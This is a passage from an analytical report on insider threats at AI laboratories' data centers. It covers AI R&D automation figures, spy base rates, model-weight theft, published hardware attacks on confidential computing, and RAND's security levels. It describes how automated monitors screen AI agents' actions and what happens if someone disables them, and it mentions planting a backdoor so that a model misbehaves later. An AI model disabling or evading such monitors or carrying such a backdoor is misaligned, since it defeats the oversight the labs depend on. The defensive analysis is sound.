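No company had a fully automated AI laboratory at the end of 2026, but two leading developers had published figures on their progress. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August more than 90 percent of the work Anthropic measured was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

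Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. A technician who replaces a failed cable probably leaves little trace in those records, so the 26 percent figure covers the work of researchers and engineers. It is almost no help in estimating how many people a data center needs.

OpenAI used a different measure. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. But people still set the priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to release, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at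 least one human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Both companies were reporting on themselves, but METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside and published its findings in November. According to Globaia, a website that summarizes the assessment, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

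### Support work that agents already do

Some support work is disappearing along with research work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. An agent can read an error log and restart a job, so a systems administrator's on-screen work is exposed to automation in much the same way as a researcher's.

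Automation also creates some new jobs with wide access. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. The people who maintain those monitors need access to a great deal of other people's work, as Snowden did at the NSA. Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators and promises them, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This is probably good for public oversight, but it increases the number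 of people who can see inside.

### The jobs that remain, and who employs them

The other remaining jobs need hands, or at least someone on the site. The table gives typical arrangements, which vary between sites.

| Job | Usual employer | What the worker can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Rack and network technician | Cloud company, or a staffing firm working for it | Servers, switches, cables and ports |
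| Hardware repairer | Cloud company, or the server maker under warranty | Opened machines, drives, circuit boards and spare parts |
| Power and cooling technician | The site's operator, with outside firms for generators and chillers | Switchgear, batteries, pumps and the systems that control them |
| Construction worker | A general contractor's subcontractors | Walls, cable routes and pipes, mostly before the computers arrive |
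| Guard | Usually a contract security firm | Doors, badges, cameras and visitor lists |
| Systems administrator | The laboratory for its own software, the cloud company for the machines underneath | Accounts, backups and management software, often from a distance |
| Supplier's employee | Chip designers, factories, server assemblers and shippers | Chips, boards and their built-in software before delivery |

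The laboratory itself employs few of these workers. For example, OpenAI uses a large site in Abilene, Texas, but Crusoe developed it and Oracle runs the computing. A guard or an electrician there may work for a fourth company that none of the three deals with directly. Elon Musk's xAI is closer to the older model because it built its own data centers around Memphis, though it also relied on contractors.

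The Manhattan Project also used contractors, such as Monsanto at Dayton, but the Army oversaw all of them. It could order an investigation of anyone on the project and remove a suspect, as it did with the chemist Clarence Hiskey. An AI laboratory that rents its computers can ask its cloud company to vet technicians and write the request into a contract. But the laboratory may not know the technicians' names, and it would have trouble noticing if one dismissed from one site was hired at another.

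### How many people work at a large site

Companies and governments usually publish job forecasts when they announce a data center. Both have a reason to overestimate, since the jobs help to justify tax breaks.

Louisiana's economic development agency announced in December 2024 that Meta's data center in Richland Parish would bring 500 permanent jobs and need about 5,000 construction workers at the peak. Microsoft expected in September 2025 that its first AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would employ about 500 people full-time, rising to about 800 once a second one opened. It expected construction to take more than 3,000 workers at its peak. Anthropic projected in November 2025 that the data centers it is building with Fluidstack in Texas and New York would create 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs.

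By these figures, three to ten people help build a site for every one who stays to run it. Most of the builders leave before there is anything worth stealing, but developers often open large sites in stages, so a crew may be pouring concrete near a hall where the computers are already running. Builders also learn where the cables and pipes go before the permanent staff do.

A laboratory that uses three or four sites of this size would depend on about 2,000 permanent support workers. This total is rough because the announcements do not always make clear whether the permanent jobs include guards and visiting repair crews. A cloud company may also bar some of its staff from the halls that a particular customer uses.

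### How far robots do this work

For decades, robotic arms in data-center tape libraries have fetched identical cartridges from identical slots. Repair is much harder to automate because a robot has to find one loose cable among thousands, pull out a heavy server without disturbing its neighbors, and handle screws and connectors that differ between models. Some operators have also tried patrol robots. Novva, a data-center company in Utah, has used four-legged Spot robots from Boston Dynamics to walk its halls and take temperature readings. These robots can replace some of a guard's rounds, but a person still has to fix any problems they find.

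Software has reduced the need for technicians more than robots have, because it lets operators postpone repairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper on a family of its AI models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors. Hardware faults caused most of them. Yet the run needed significant manual intervention only three times, because software detected the failures and restarted the work. Technicians could then replace the parts later, and the operator could choose to schedule them during the day and in pairs.

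Microsoft went further with an experiment that ended in 2020. It sealed more than 850 servers in a steel cylinder and left them on the seabed off Scotland for two years, where nobody could repair them. They failed about one-eighth as often as similar servers on land. The experiment shows that a hall full of computers can run for a long time without visitors, but these servers did ordinary computing. AI processors run much hotter and cost far more, so the owner of an AI cluster would be less willing to leave broken ones in place.

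Even good repair robots would not eliminate the insider problem. The operator would still need someone to service the robots and someone to control them, and a person who could command every robot in a building could affect more of it than a technician working by hand. The operator would, however, benefit from having fewer people to vet.

### A base-rate calculation

The Manhattan Project's spy rate gives a rough estimate of how likely a workforce of 2,000 is to contain a spy. The ten known sources, plus Joseph Weinberg and the unreachable "Bir," make 12 among about 200,000 people.

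That is a rate of 6 in 100,000. If each of *n* workers has the same independent chance *p* of being a spy, the chance that none of them is one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.00006 and *n* = 2,000, the result is about 11 percent. The answer changes a lot with the choice of comparison group:

| Wartime group | Sources | People | Expected spies among 2,000 | Chance of at least one |
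|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project, support workers only | 5 | 200,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Whole project | 12 | 200,000 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Los Alamos | 4 | About 5,500 | 1.5 | 77% |
| Soldiers in the two engineer detachments at Los Alamos, support workers only | 2 | About 2,300 | 1.7 | 82% |

At the project-wide rate, an employer with about 11,600 workers would have an even chance of employing at least one spy, compared with only about 950 workers at the Los Alamos rate.

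Small numbers add to the uncertainty. If the four spies at Los Alamos turned up by luck, the underlying rate could reasonably have produced anything from one to ten, which alone would put the 77 percent anywhere between about 33 and 98 percent. The same calculation for the whole project gives about 6 to 19 percent. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is not the main reason for the difference. The bomb was at Los Alamos, and Soviet intelligence tried hardest to place people there or recruit those already there.

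Neither rate is easy to apply to an AI laboratory. The project-wide figure includes tens of thousands of construction workers and plant operators who did not know what they were helping to make and whom spy services had little reason to approach. A technician at a well-known AI data center usually knows whose computers are in the building, and foreign governments can learn this from the news. Los Alamos therefore seems the better comparison, but the Soviet services in the 1940s could draw on a political movement inside the target country whose members would spy without pay, an advantage that probably no government has today. Greenglass, Seborer and Hall all had communist ties, and without such ties the Los Alamos rate might have been close to zero.

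Several smaller problems push in different directions:

- Undiscovered spies would raise the rate. If investigators found only half of the wartime sources, the project-wide figure for 2,000 workers goes from 11 to 21 percent.
- Turnover matters because the formula counts people and an employer counts posts. If 30 percent of the 2,000 leave and are replaced each year, about 3,800 people will have held the jobs after three years, and the 11 percent becomes 20.
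- Spies recruit one another, so their chances are not independent. Julius Rosenberg brought in both Greenglass and McNutt. For the same average number of spies, clustering makes it more likely that a given workforce has none at all, and also more likely that it has several.

The calculation also doesn't cover what a spy manages to do once in place. Bir counts as one of the 12, though he is not known to have delivered anything. Still, even the low rate gives a workforce of 2,000 roughly a one in nine chance of having a spy, which is a reason to worry even if one bad employee in 20,000 sounds like too few to matter. But assuming that a prized laboratory must already have a spy among its technicians would mean relying on a rate from a single site in unusual political circumstances.

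### Pay, contracts and motives today

The same bribe is worth more to someone who earns less. The lower of the two reported figures for the Tesla offer, $500,000, is ten years' wages for a technician on $50,000 a year but only six months' pay for a researcher on $1 million. A recruiter with a fixed budget would therefore have a better chance with the technician, provided the technician had access to something useful. Pay is also one of the few risk factors an employer can change directly. Giving 500 support workers an extra $10,000 a year each would cost $5 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on the equipment they maintain. The raise might reduce resentment and turnover, but it would be far smaller than the bribe.

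Contract work makes the problem harder to see, but there is less evidence that it makes people disloyal. Snowden was a contractor, as were the support agents in India who sold pictures of Coinbase accounts. But Ding at Google and the TSMC engineers were employees of the companies they stole from, and the man accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI is also an employee. A stronger reason for concern is that contract workers often expect to leave soon. Construction crews know that their jobs will end, and contractors can lose a customer at short notice, as TaskUs's staff in Indore found. A worker who expects to be gone in a month has less to lose, and may be working for someone else by the time anyone becomes suspicious.

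Money is unlikely to be the only motive. Among the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990, divided loyalties were the main motive nearly as often as money was. A government can also put pressure on a worker's relatives, which costs less than a bribe and gives the worker a reason to keep quiet. The AI industry may add other motives. Some workers might think the technology is dangerous and want to slow it down by leaking or breaking something, and others might resent a company whose products threaten their friends' jobs. It is hard to say how common either feeling is in a data center, though the Oak Ridge cable saboteur was probably disgruntled too.

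### Whether AI makes recruiting easier

A recruiter used to need a person for every conversation. AI could change that if it can persuade people about as well as a skilled human, and the best available test suggests that it does better in some settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

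In three of the experiments, the persuaders tried to change people's minds about British policy. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching the debaters with a tool built around the AI narrowed the gap only slightly. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage therefore seems to come from volume. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the restricted version made about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

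The fourth experiment is closer to recruitment because it asked people to give something up. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Giving away part of £1 is very different from committing a crime that carries years in prison. The participants had also signed up for paid online studies, and they talked to strangers by text. Greenglass's wife recruited him, and Kriuchkov traveled to Nevada to make his offer even though he already knew the Tesla employee. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Presenting many facts also seems poorly suited to recruiting an insider, because someone deciding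 whether to plug in a stranger's device is more likely to wonder whether he will get paid and whether he will get caught.

The effects faded as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation. This fading matters most for the older kind of spying, where someone like Walker had to keep delivering for years. A single visit to a server room requires the worker's cooperation only once, but he could still change his mind before his next shift, whereas the participants could donate as soon as they finished chatting. The study did not test whether repeated conversations, which a patient recruiter would try, would keep the effect alive.

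AI would probably help a spy service more with finding and approaching people than with persuading them. It could search professional profiles for people who work at a given site, look for signs of debt or a grievance, and write a plausible job offer in each person's first language. Each step would let a small team approach many more people, but the experiments do not measure any of this.

Approaching more people also makes the recruiter more likely to be reported. Suppose each person approached has a one in ten chance of telling his employer. A recruiter who contacts one person will probably go unreported, but one who contacts 20 has an 88 percent chance of being reported at least once. That risk may not matter to criminals who hide behind false names abroad, but it matters a good deal to an intelligence service that wants to keep a source in place for years, because a single report could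 lead the company to check everyone else at the site.

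## 2026: What these workers could pass on or damage

A recruiter who found a willing technician could ask him for an AI laboratory's model weights, its methods and code for training new models, or the designs of its chips and sites. The recruiter could also ask him to tamper with or shut down machinery that the laboratory depends on. Guards and technicians work much closer to some of these targets than to others.

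### The size of the weights

A worker can steal model weights without understanding AI, just as Walker could sell cipher keys without understanding the Navy's plans. The buyer can test the weights by running them.

Companies that keep their weights secret seldom say how large their models are. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, do publish the numbers. Mistral (2026), a French developer, lists 1.05 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, for Mistral Large 4, which it released on November 5. Developers often store each parameter in one byte when they run a model, so the file comes to

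1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes

One ordinary drive can hold about that much, and the larger drives in data centers hold many times more. A 100-megabit-per-second internet link carries 12.5 million bytes a second, so sending the file would take about 23 hours. A link a hundred times faster would take 14 minutes. Using two bytes per parameter would double the file size and these times, while using half a byte would halve them, with some loss of quality.

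Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters, about 5 percent, for any one piece of text. A thief would still need all the parameters, because the model uses different ones for different pieces of text.

The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal over a network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) counts size as one of the defender's two main advantages, along with the predictability of a model server's activity. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats the volume of data as an obstacle for the attacker. The first paper assumes that nobody steals the device holding the model, and the second assumes that the attacker cannot copy the weights to a USB drive. These assumptions are sensible for research on network monitoring, but they exclude technicians, who can carry a terabyte out of a building as easily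 as a kilobyte.

How close a technician gets to a model's weights depends on the site. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a model in training stays in a few closely managed clusters and keeps changing. Once the model is finished and in service, the developer copies its weights to rented hardware in many places, where they stay loaded for long periods. Technicians at an ordinary site that runs the model for customers may therefore be closer to the finished weights than those at the famous site where it was trained.

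### Why a drive is not enough

Encryption makes the contents of a drive look like random numbers. The operator normally keeps the key in a separate system, which releases it only to approved servers. A technician who steals only the encrypted drive cannot read it, just as a Soviet ship that recorded American naval messages could not read them without a key list from Walker. Trying every possible key with all the world's computers would take longer than the age of the universe.

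He may not have the whole file either, since large storage systems often spread one file over many drives. Taking an AI processor would not help him, because its memory goes blank when it loses power.

The weights are vulnerable while in use because a computer has to decrypt them first. A running AI server is therefore rather like one of the open safes at wartime Los Alamos. Processors with confidential computing are meant to protect the weights by keeping data encrypted in memory, so that the people who operate the machine should not be able to read it.

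Nvidia, which makes most AI processors, offers its own version. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it protects the weights in the main processor, in the AI processor's memory and on the links between them. Jain and colleagues write that the system encrypts the links but leaves the weights unencrypted in the AI processor's memory, where it only controls which software may read them. Someone who could probe the chip itself might still get them. That memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, so probing it would probably take a well-equipped laboratory rather than a technician with hand tools.

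A more ordinary problem is that most models in service run without the protection, according to Jain and colleagues, who estimate that it adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent. They have a defense of their own to promote, but a company that sells fast answers could plausibly leave the protection off to avoid that delay.

### Three attacks on confidential computing

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks that broke Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing. All three required someone to attach a cheap device inside the server. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's protection features, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

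| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
| Cost of the device | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Protection broken | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Extracted data from protected memory | Extracted the key with which a server proves it is genuine, within 45 minutes | Extracted such keys from newer Intel servers and passed Nvidia's check without protection |
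| Chipmakers' position | Outside the scope of protection | Outside the scope of protection | Outside the scope of protection |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which would have limited it to governments and well-funded laboratories. They built theirs for less, using second-hand parts.

Before a laboratory sends its weights to a rented machine, it can request a report that the machine's protection is switched on, signed with a key that proves the server is genuine. Anyone with a stolen key can forge that report for a different machine, and the laboratory might then send its weights to an unprotected computer that had passed every check. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that this also undermines Nvidia's system, which relies on the main processor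 to confirm that the whole setup can be trusted.

None of the teams took weights from an AI company, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The attacks also need more than physical access. Chuang and colleagues controlled the software that ran their servers, and a rack technician usually lacks that control. A thief might need both a technician and a systems administrator, or one person who does both jobs.

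KU Leuven says data-center maintenance staff are a possible route for the Battering RAM attack and warns that it can be carried out without leaving a trace. This presumably means no trace on the computer, since a camera could still film the technician opening the server.

Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with such a device, and that it would not list the attacks in the public catalog of security flaws. It added that a setting on its newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for the TEE.fail attack, and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* it says the same about what appears to be Battering RAM.

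The companies had published these limits beforehand, so the replies are fair. But customers buy confidential computing largely to avoid having to trust the people who run the machines, and SecurityWeek describes it as a defense even against malicious insiders. With these limits, customers still depend on guards and the people who vet technicians for that protection.

The weakness is unlikely to be fixed quickly because it lies in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize repeats, much as the Venona codebreakers exploited duplicated one-time pad sheets. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix this on existing processors with an update.

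Sakurai (2026) also considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware. *TEE Anchor* proposes that each organization sign a certificate for every processor it owns. The check adds about five milliseconds and would expose a thief's machine posing as the organization's. It would not help against the organization's own technicians, because Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the machines and makes the organization responsible for keeping them out.

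### Training methods and code

A laboratory's methods include how it chooses data, which experiments failed, and which settings kept a large training run stable. A worker would have to understand these methods to explain them, but he could copy files describing them without understanding them, as the secretary Tina did with her metallurgical reports. A rack technician rarely sees such files, while a systems administrator may be able to open all of them.

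An automated laboratory probably has a fuller written record of its methods than a human one. Los Alamos physicists worked out much of theirs in conversation, whereas AI agents leave transcripts of what they tried and why. Staff who maintain the agents' monitoring systems can read the research in plain language. They might not know which of 100,000 transcripts mattered, but someone who bought the transcripts could sort through them quickly with a language model.

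MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that drawings of a weapon are of limited use without the people who know how to build it. Their argument applies less well to an AI laboratory. If a model does most of the research, its weights contain much of the skill that a human team would have, and a thief who copies them gets that skill too. He would still lack the judgment of the people who set the priorities and the practical knowledge of those who keep tens of thousands of processors running. For that practical knowledge, he might need a technician to do what Schaab did in Baghdad.

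Workers outside the computer halls could pick up smaller pieces of information. The recorder at OpenAI was in a conference room, where people discuss plans before writing them down. A power technician can see how much electricity a cluster draws and could probably tell when a large training run started and stopped. These readings resemble the output figures that Koval could have copied at Dayton. They would help a rival estimate the laboratory's schedule but would not help it build the laboratory's model.

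### Chips and buildings

Technicians handle chips every day, but they can learn little from a finished chip about how to make one. Its parts are far too small to see, and copying them requires a factory like TSMC's. Many AI processors are also sold openly, so a government can buy one or smuggle one in. Most of the secrets are at the companies that design and manufacture the chips, where Ding's and Chen's cases arose. Employees of a server maker may see drawings of boards months before a data center opens, and they could photograph the drawings even if they couldn't explain them.

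Workers know the buildings better than the researchers do. An electrician knows which cables feed which hall, and a guard knows when the shifts change and which camera is broken. Satellite photographs and planning documents already show a site's location, size and rough power needs. The details that remain secret would mainly help someone plan a break-in or place another agent, as Greenglass's report on the Los Alamos buildings might have.

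### Planted devices and outages

If the reports about Natanz are right, Van Sabben brought in a program that others had written. A data-center worker could likewise bring in a device that others had built. He would need to know only where to put it, and installing equipment is a normal part of his job. A hidden device can keep collecting information after he leaves the company, but it can also remain in a rack for years as evidence, with a maintenance record showing who was there.

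Causing an outage requires even less help. Whoever drove nails into the Oak Ridge cables needed only to know that they mattered. The cost of a short outage is easy to estimate. If a training cluster has 100,000 processors and an hour on each is worth $2, roughly what customers pay to rent one, a day of idleness wastes

100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million

If a saboteur abruptly stopped a training run, the laboratory would probably lose only the work done since it last saved a copy of the model's weights, which developers do at regular intervals. Meta's training run for Llama 3 survived its many interruptions this way. To delay a laboratory by months, a saboteur would have to damage equipment that takes months to replace, and even then a company with several sites could move its most important work elsewhere.

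Those frequent breakdowns, however, make sabotage harder to recognize. The wartime counterintelligence corps investigated each breakdown, but a data center with several interruptions a day can't, so careful sabotage might be mistaken for ordinary failures for some time. Damage to power or cooling equipment would attract more attention because that equipment fails less often.

Automated laboratories also depend on monitors that screen their agents' actions. Anthropic's monitor blocked about 28 actions an hour in August 2026. If a worker disabled it and the agents kept running, actions like those would go ahead. Many might be harmless, but nobody would know in advance which. A sensible design would stop the agents whenever the monitor failed, so disabling it would cause an expensive pause instead of letting unscreened actions through.

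Altering a model so that it misbehaves later would do more harm than an outage. This takes expertise, but a foreign service could build that expertise into a program, as Stuxnet's makers did. The technician would only have to connect a device carrying the program, though encryption and software checks could still block it.

### How long a stolen copy stays valuable

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. Estimates of a stolen copy's value are therefore based on how quickly other models catch up.

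The best free alternative is an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. Both figures are based on test scores, and some developers tune their models to do well on tests, so the lag in everyday work may be longer.

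Suppose a thief copies a model on the day of its release and needs a month to get it working. If an equally good model becomes free to download three months after the release, he has a two-month advantage. If that takes a year, he has eleven months. If the laboratory had kept the model to itself for six months before releasing it, and he stole it at the start of that period, his advantage in these two cases would be eight and seventeen months respectively. A thief therefore gains most from a model that the public doesn't yet have, and an automated laboratory has a strong reason to use its best model internally first.

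The owner may replace a model even sooner. Anthropic released three versions of its largest model, Claude Opus, between May and November 2025, about three months apart. A copy of the first would have been out of date by August, just as a list of Navy cipher settings went out of date when the settings changed.

A stolen model loses commercial value as it ages, much as Walker's key lists became useless for reading new messages, but it keeps every ability it had on the day of the theft. If it can help someone break into computer networks, it can still do so years later, although defenders may by then have repaired the flaws it can find. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

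The same agenda warns that a rival country could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" by stealing weights. Open-weight models are only three to twelve months behind, so "years" seems too long for a model already on sale. That estimate is more plausible for an unreleased model that speeds up research, because a thief with a great deal of computing power could use it to build the next model and might then stay level with the owner.

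### What a thief needs to run the model

A criminal group or any government could afford the hardware just to run a model the size of Mistral Large 4. The model's 1.05 terabytes have to fit in the memory of the AI processors. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has about 1.13 terabytes, which leaves little room for the computation itself, so two such servers are a more comfortable minimum. Each costs several hundred thousand dollars.

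The thief would need far more hardware to run an automated laboratory. If one server could support 50 agents, which is only a guess, matching Anthropic's 30,000 agents would take 600 servers with 4,800 processors in total. At $2 an hour per processor, they would cost about $84 million a year. A large state could easily afford that, but most criminals and small countries could not. Training a successor would take many more processors, and export controls may make those harder for some governments to get than the stolen file.

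The thief also needs software that can run the model. Free programs can run open-weight models, but a secret model may have an unusual structure, so a copy of the laboratory's own code would save time. This is one reason to recruit an administrator rather than a technician.

A lasting source can give a spy service more than a single theft, but with a greater risk of discovery. If a laboratory releases a new model every three months, a stolen model is the latest version for only about three months. A source who delivered every release for two years could keep the service nearly up to date throughout, and might also explain what the laboratory planned next. But if each of the eight deliveries carried a 5 percent risk of discovery, the chance of the company catching the source at some point would be 34 percent.

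Whether a buyer wants a single copy or a lasting source probably depends on how capable its own laboratories are. A state with strong researchers and plenty of processors might need only one good copy to catch up and could then continue alone. A weaker state would fall behind again within months, as the Soviets did when Whitworth's key lists stopped, and would need the source to stay in place.

### Comparison with Greenglass, Koval and Walker

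The last four rows of the table describe typical jobs, and no worker in them is known to have delivered anything of the kind.

| Worker | Closest access | Need to understand it? | When the buyer could use it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenglass | Lens molds and other soldiers' talk | Yes, and he got parts wrong | After years of engineering | Years |
| Koval | Plants, processes and polonium measurements | For the processes, but not for output figures | Site details at once, processes after laboratory work | Years for the processes, months for output figures |
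| Walker | Cipher keys | No | At once, with the right machine and recordings | Until the settings changed, though old messages stayed readable |
| Rack technician | Drives, servers and cables | No | At once if the drive is unencrypted; otherwise only with a key | Months to about a year and a half as a commercial advantage |
| Systems administrator | Code, transcripts and sometimes keys | Only to choose what to take | Weights at once, methods after experiments | Months for weights, perhaps longer for methods |
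| Power or cooling technician | Electrical records and control systems | A little | An outage takes effect at once | Until the repair |
| Guard | Doors, cameras and meeting rooms | No | At once, if someone else is ready to enter | As long as the access or the planted device lasts |

The systems administrator is the most worrying of the four because he can combine Walker's access to keys with something like Koval's freedom to move between compartments. The technician could be as dangerous as Walker at a careless site, but at a careful one he has access to encrypted drives without the keys, and he would be more useful for installing a device than for removing a drive. None of the four is much like Greenglass, who was valuable for what he knew from his own trade. A closer match would be a machinist at a server maker who knew why a new cooling plate kept cracking.

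### Two ways to see a leak

Most people who write about securing model weights have theft by a rival state in mind. On this view, a country that spends little on research gets a model that cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It can use the model against the developer's country, without the restrictions the developer built in. The race between the two countries also tightens, which may leave both with less time for safety. The atomic precedent supports part of this. The Soviet Union got its bomb sooner because of its spies, and the United States had to plan for a nuclear-armed opponent earlier than it expected.

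Others would see a leak as a limit on the power a company or government could gain over everyone else if it alone had a very capable AI. Some of the atomic spies reasoned similarly. Theodore Hall wrote in the 1990s that he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons, and Greenglass told Moscow about colleagues who thought the Soviet Union should know about the bomb. Their defenders can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union got one. The balance between the two powers may be part of the reason, but there is no way to test this.

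The argument about exclusive control is a weak justification for a secret sale. A technician who sells model weights to a foreign intelligence service creates a second secret owner, and the public gains no say over either. Even if he published the weights, the benefits would go mostly to those who could afford thousands of processors, and the safeguards would be easy to remove. He would also be making an irreversible decision for everyone else, probably without knowing much about what the model could do. Theft is not always the only alternative to a monopoly, because developers can lawfully release weights themselves, as Mistral does.

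The argument is stronger for information about what the owner is doing. If a laboratory secretly used its models to deceive a regulator or to help someone seize power, a worker could expose this without giving anyone the weights. In the past, such a project would have needed hundreds of researchers, any of whom might have refused or talked. An automated laboratory needs far fewer, so the remaining administrators, technicians and guards may be among the last people able to object.

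## 1960s–2026: Safeguards against insiders with physical access

Armed forces have for decades had to protect nuclear weapons and cipher keys from the technicians and guards they depend on. Many of the measures that security specialists now propose for AI data centers come from that experience.

### Nuclear weapons and cipher keys

By the early 1960s, US forces applied a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody could be alone with one, and each person had to understand the task well enough to notice if the other did something wrong. Such a rule would have made Johnson's thefts at Orly much harder, since he sometimes worked the night shift alone. It would not have stopped Greenglass, who wrote his reports from memory away from the laboratory.

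The two-person rule has been difficult to put into practice. After Snowden's leak in 2013, the NSA's director promised to apply it to systems administrators. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency still did not consistently secure the server racks in its data centers and machine rooms. That month the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA. The government estimated that he had taken home up to 50 terabytes of material over about two decades.

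The second person may also be a spy. At the Manhattan Project's overall rate, a workforce of 2,000 would have about an 11 percent chance of including at least one spy and a 0.7 percent chance of including at least two. At the Los Alamos rate, the chances are 77 and 43 percent. To work together, the two spies would also have to know about each other and be on the same shift. Greenglass and Seborer served in the same division, but nothing suggests that either knew the other was spying. Walker is a more worrying example because he recruited his own accomplices.

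Reliability programs try to remove risky people before they do anything wrong. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program, which also dates from the 1960s, covers people who work with nuclear weapons, including technicians. Supervisors and medical staff watch for heavy drinking, drug use, debt and mental illness. In the mid-1970s the program covered well over 100,000 people and removed about 5,000 a year. A similar program might have caught Lonetree, who drank heavily, or Walker when he was deep in debt. Koval would probably have passed, as Christopher Cooke did. Cooke, an officer on a Titan missile crew, took information about the missiles to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980 and 1981.

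Background checks also go out of date, and Walker said he had forged the paperwork for one of his reinvestigations. The US government has since largely replaced checks every few years with continuous vetting, in which computers keep searching criminal and financial records. That might have flagged Walker's debts, but it did not stop Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard computer network technician in Massachusetts, from posting secret documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Supervisors had warned him about looking at intelligence he did not need, and the Air Force's inspector general found that some people in his unit had deliberately withheld what they knew. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

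The last of the older safeguards is the inventory. Keepers of cipher keys number each key list, make the holder sign for it, and count the lists regularly. A Defense Department checklist reproduced on cyber.trackr.live requires organizations to designate a person responsible for cipher material, but rates failure to do so as low severity. A count might have exposed the secretary Tina while her reports were out of the office, but it could not have exposed Walker, because he only copied his lists.

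Nuclear plants weigh the material that comes in and goes out, but some always sticks to pipes and filters, so they have to tolerate small losses. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at an institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to stay within the permitted loss. The police caught him by chance while arresting neighbors who had stolen batteries.

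### RAND's five security levels

Most current proposals for protecting AI models start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American research organization. RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels, each adding to the measures of the one below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Insiders | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not covered | The cloud provider's ordinary data-center security |
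| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Outside the threat model | Guards, entry only with authorization, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | An insider-threat program, approval by several people for sensitive access | Frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
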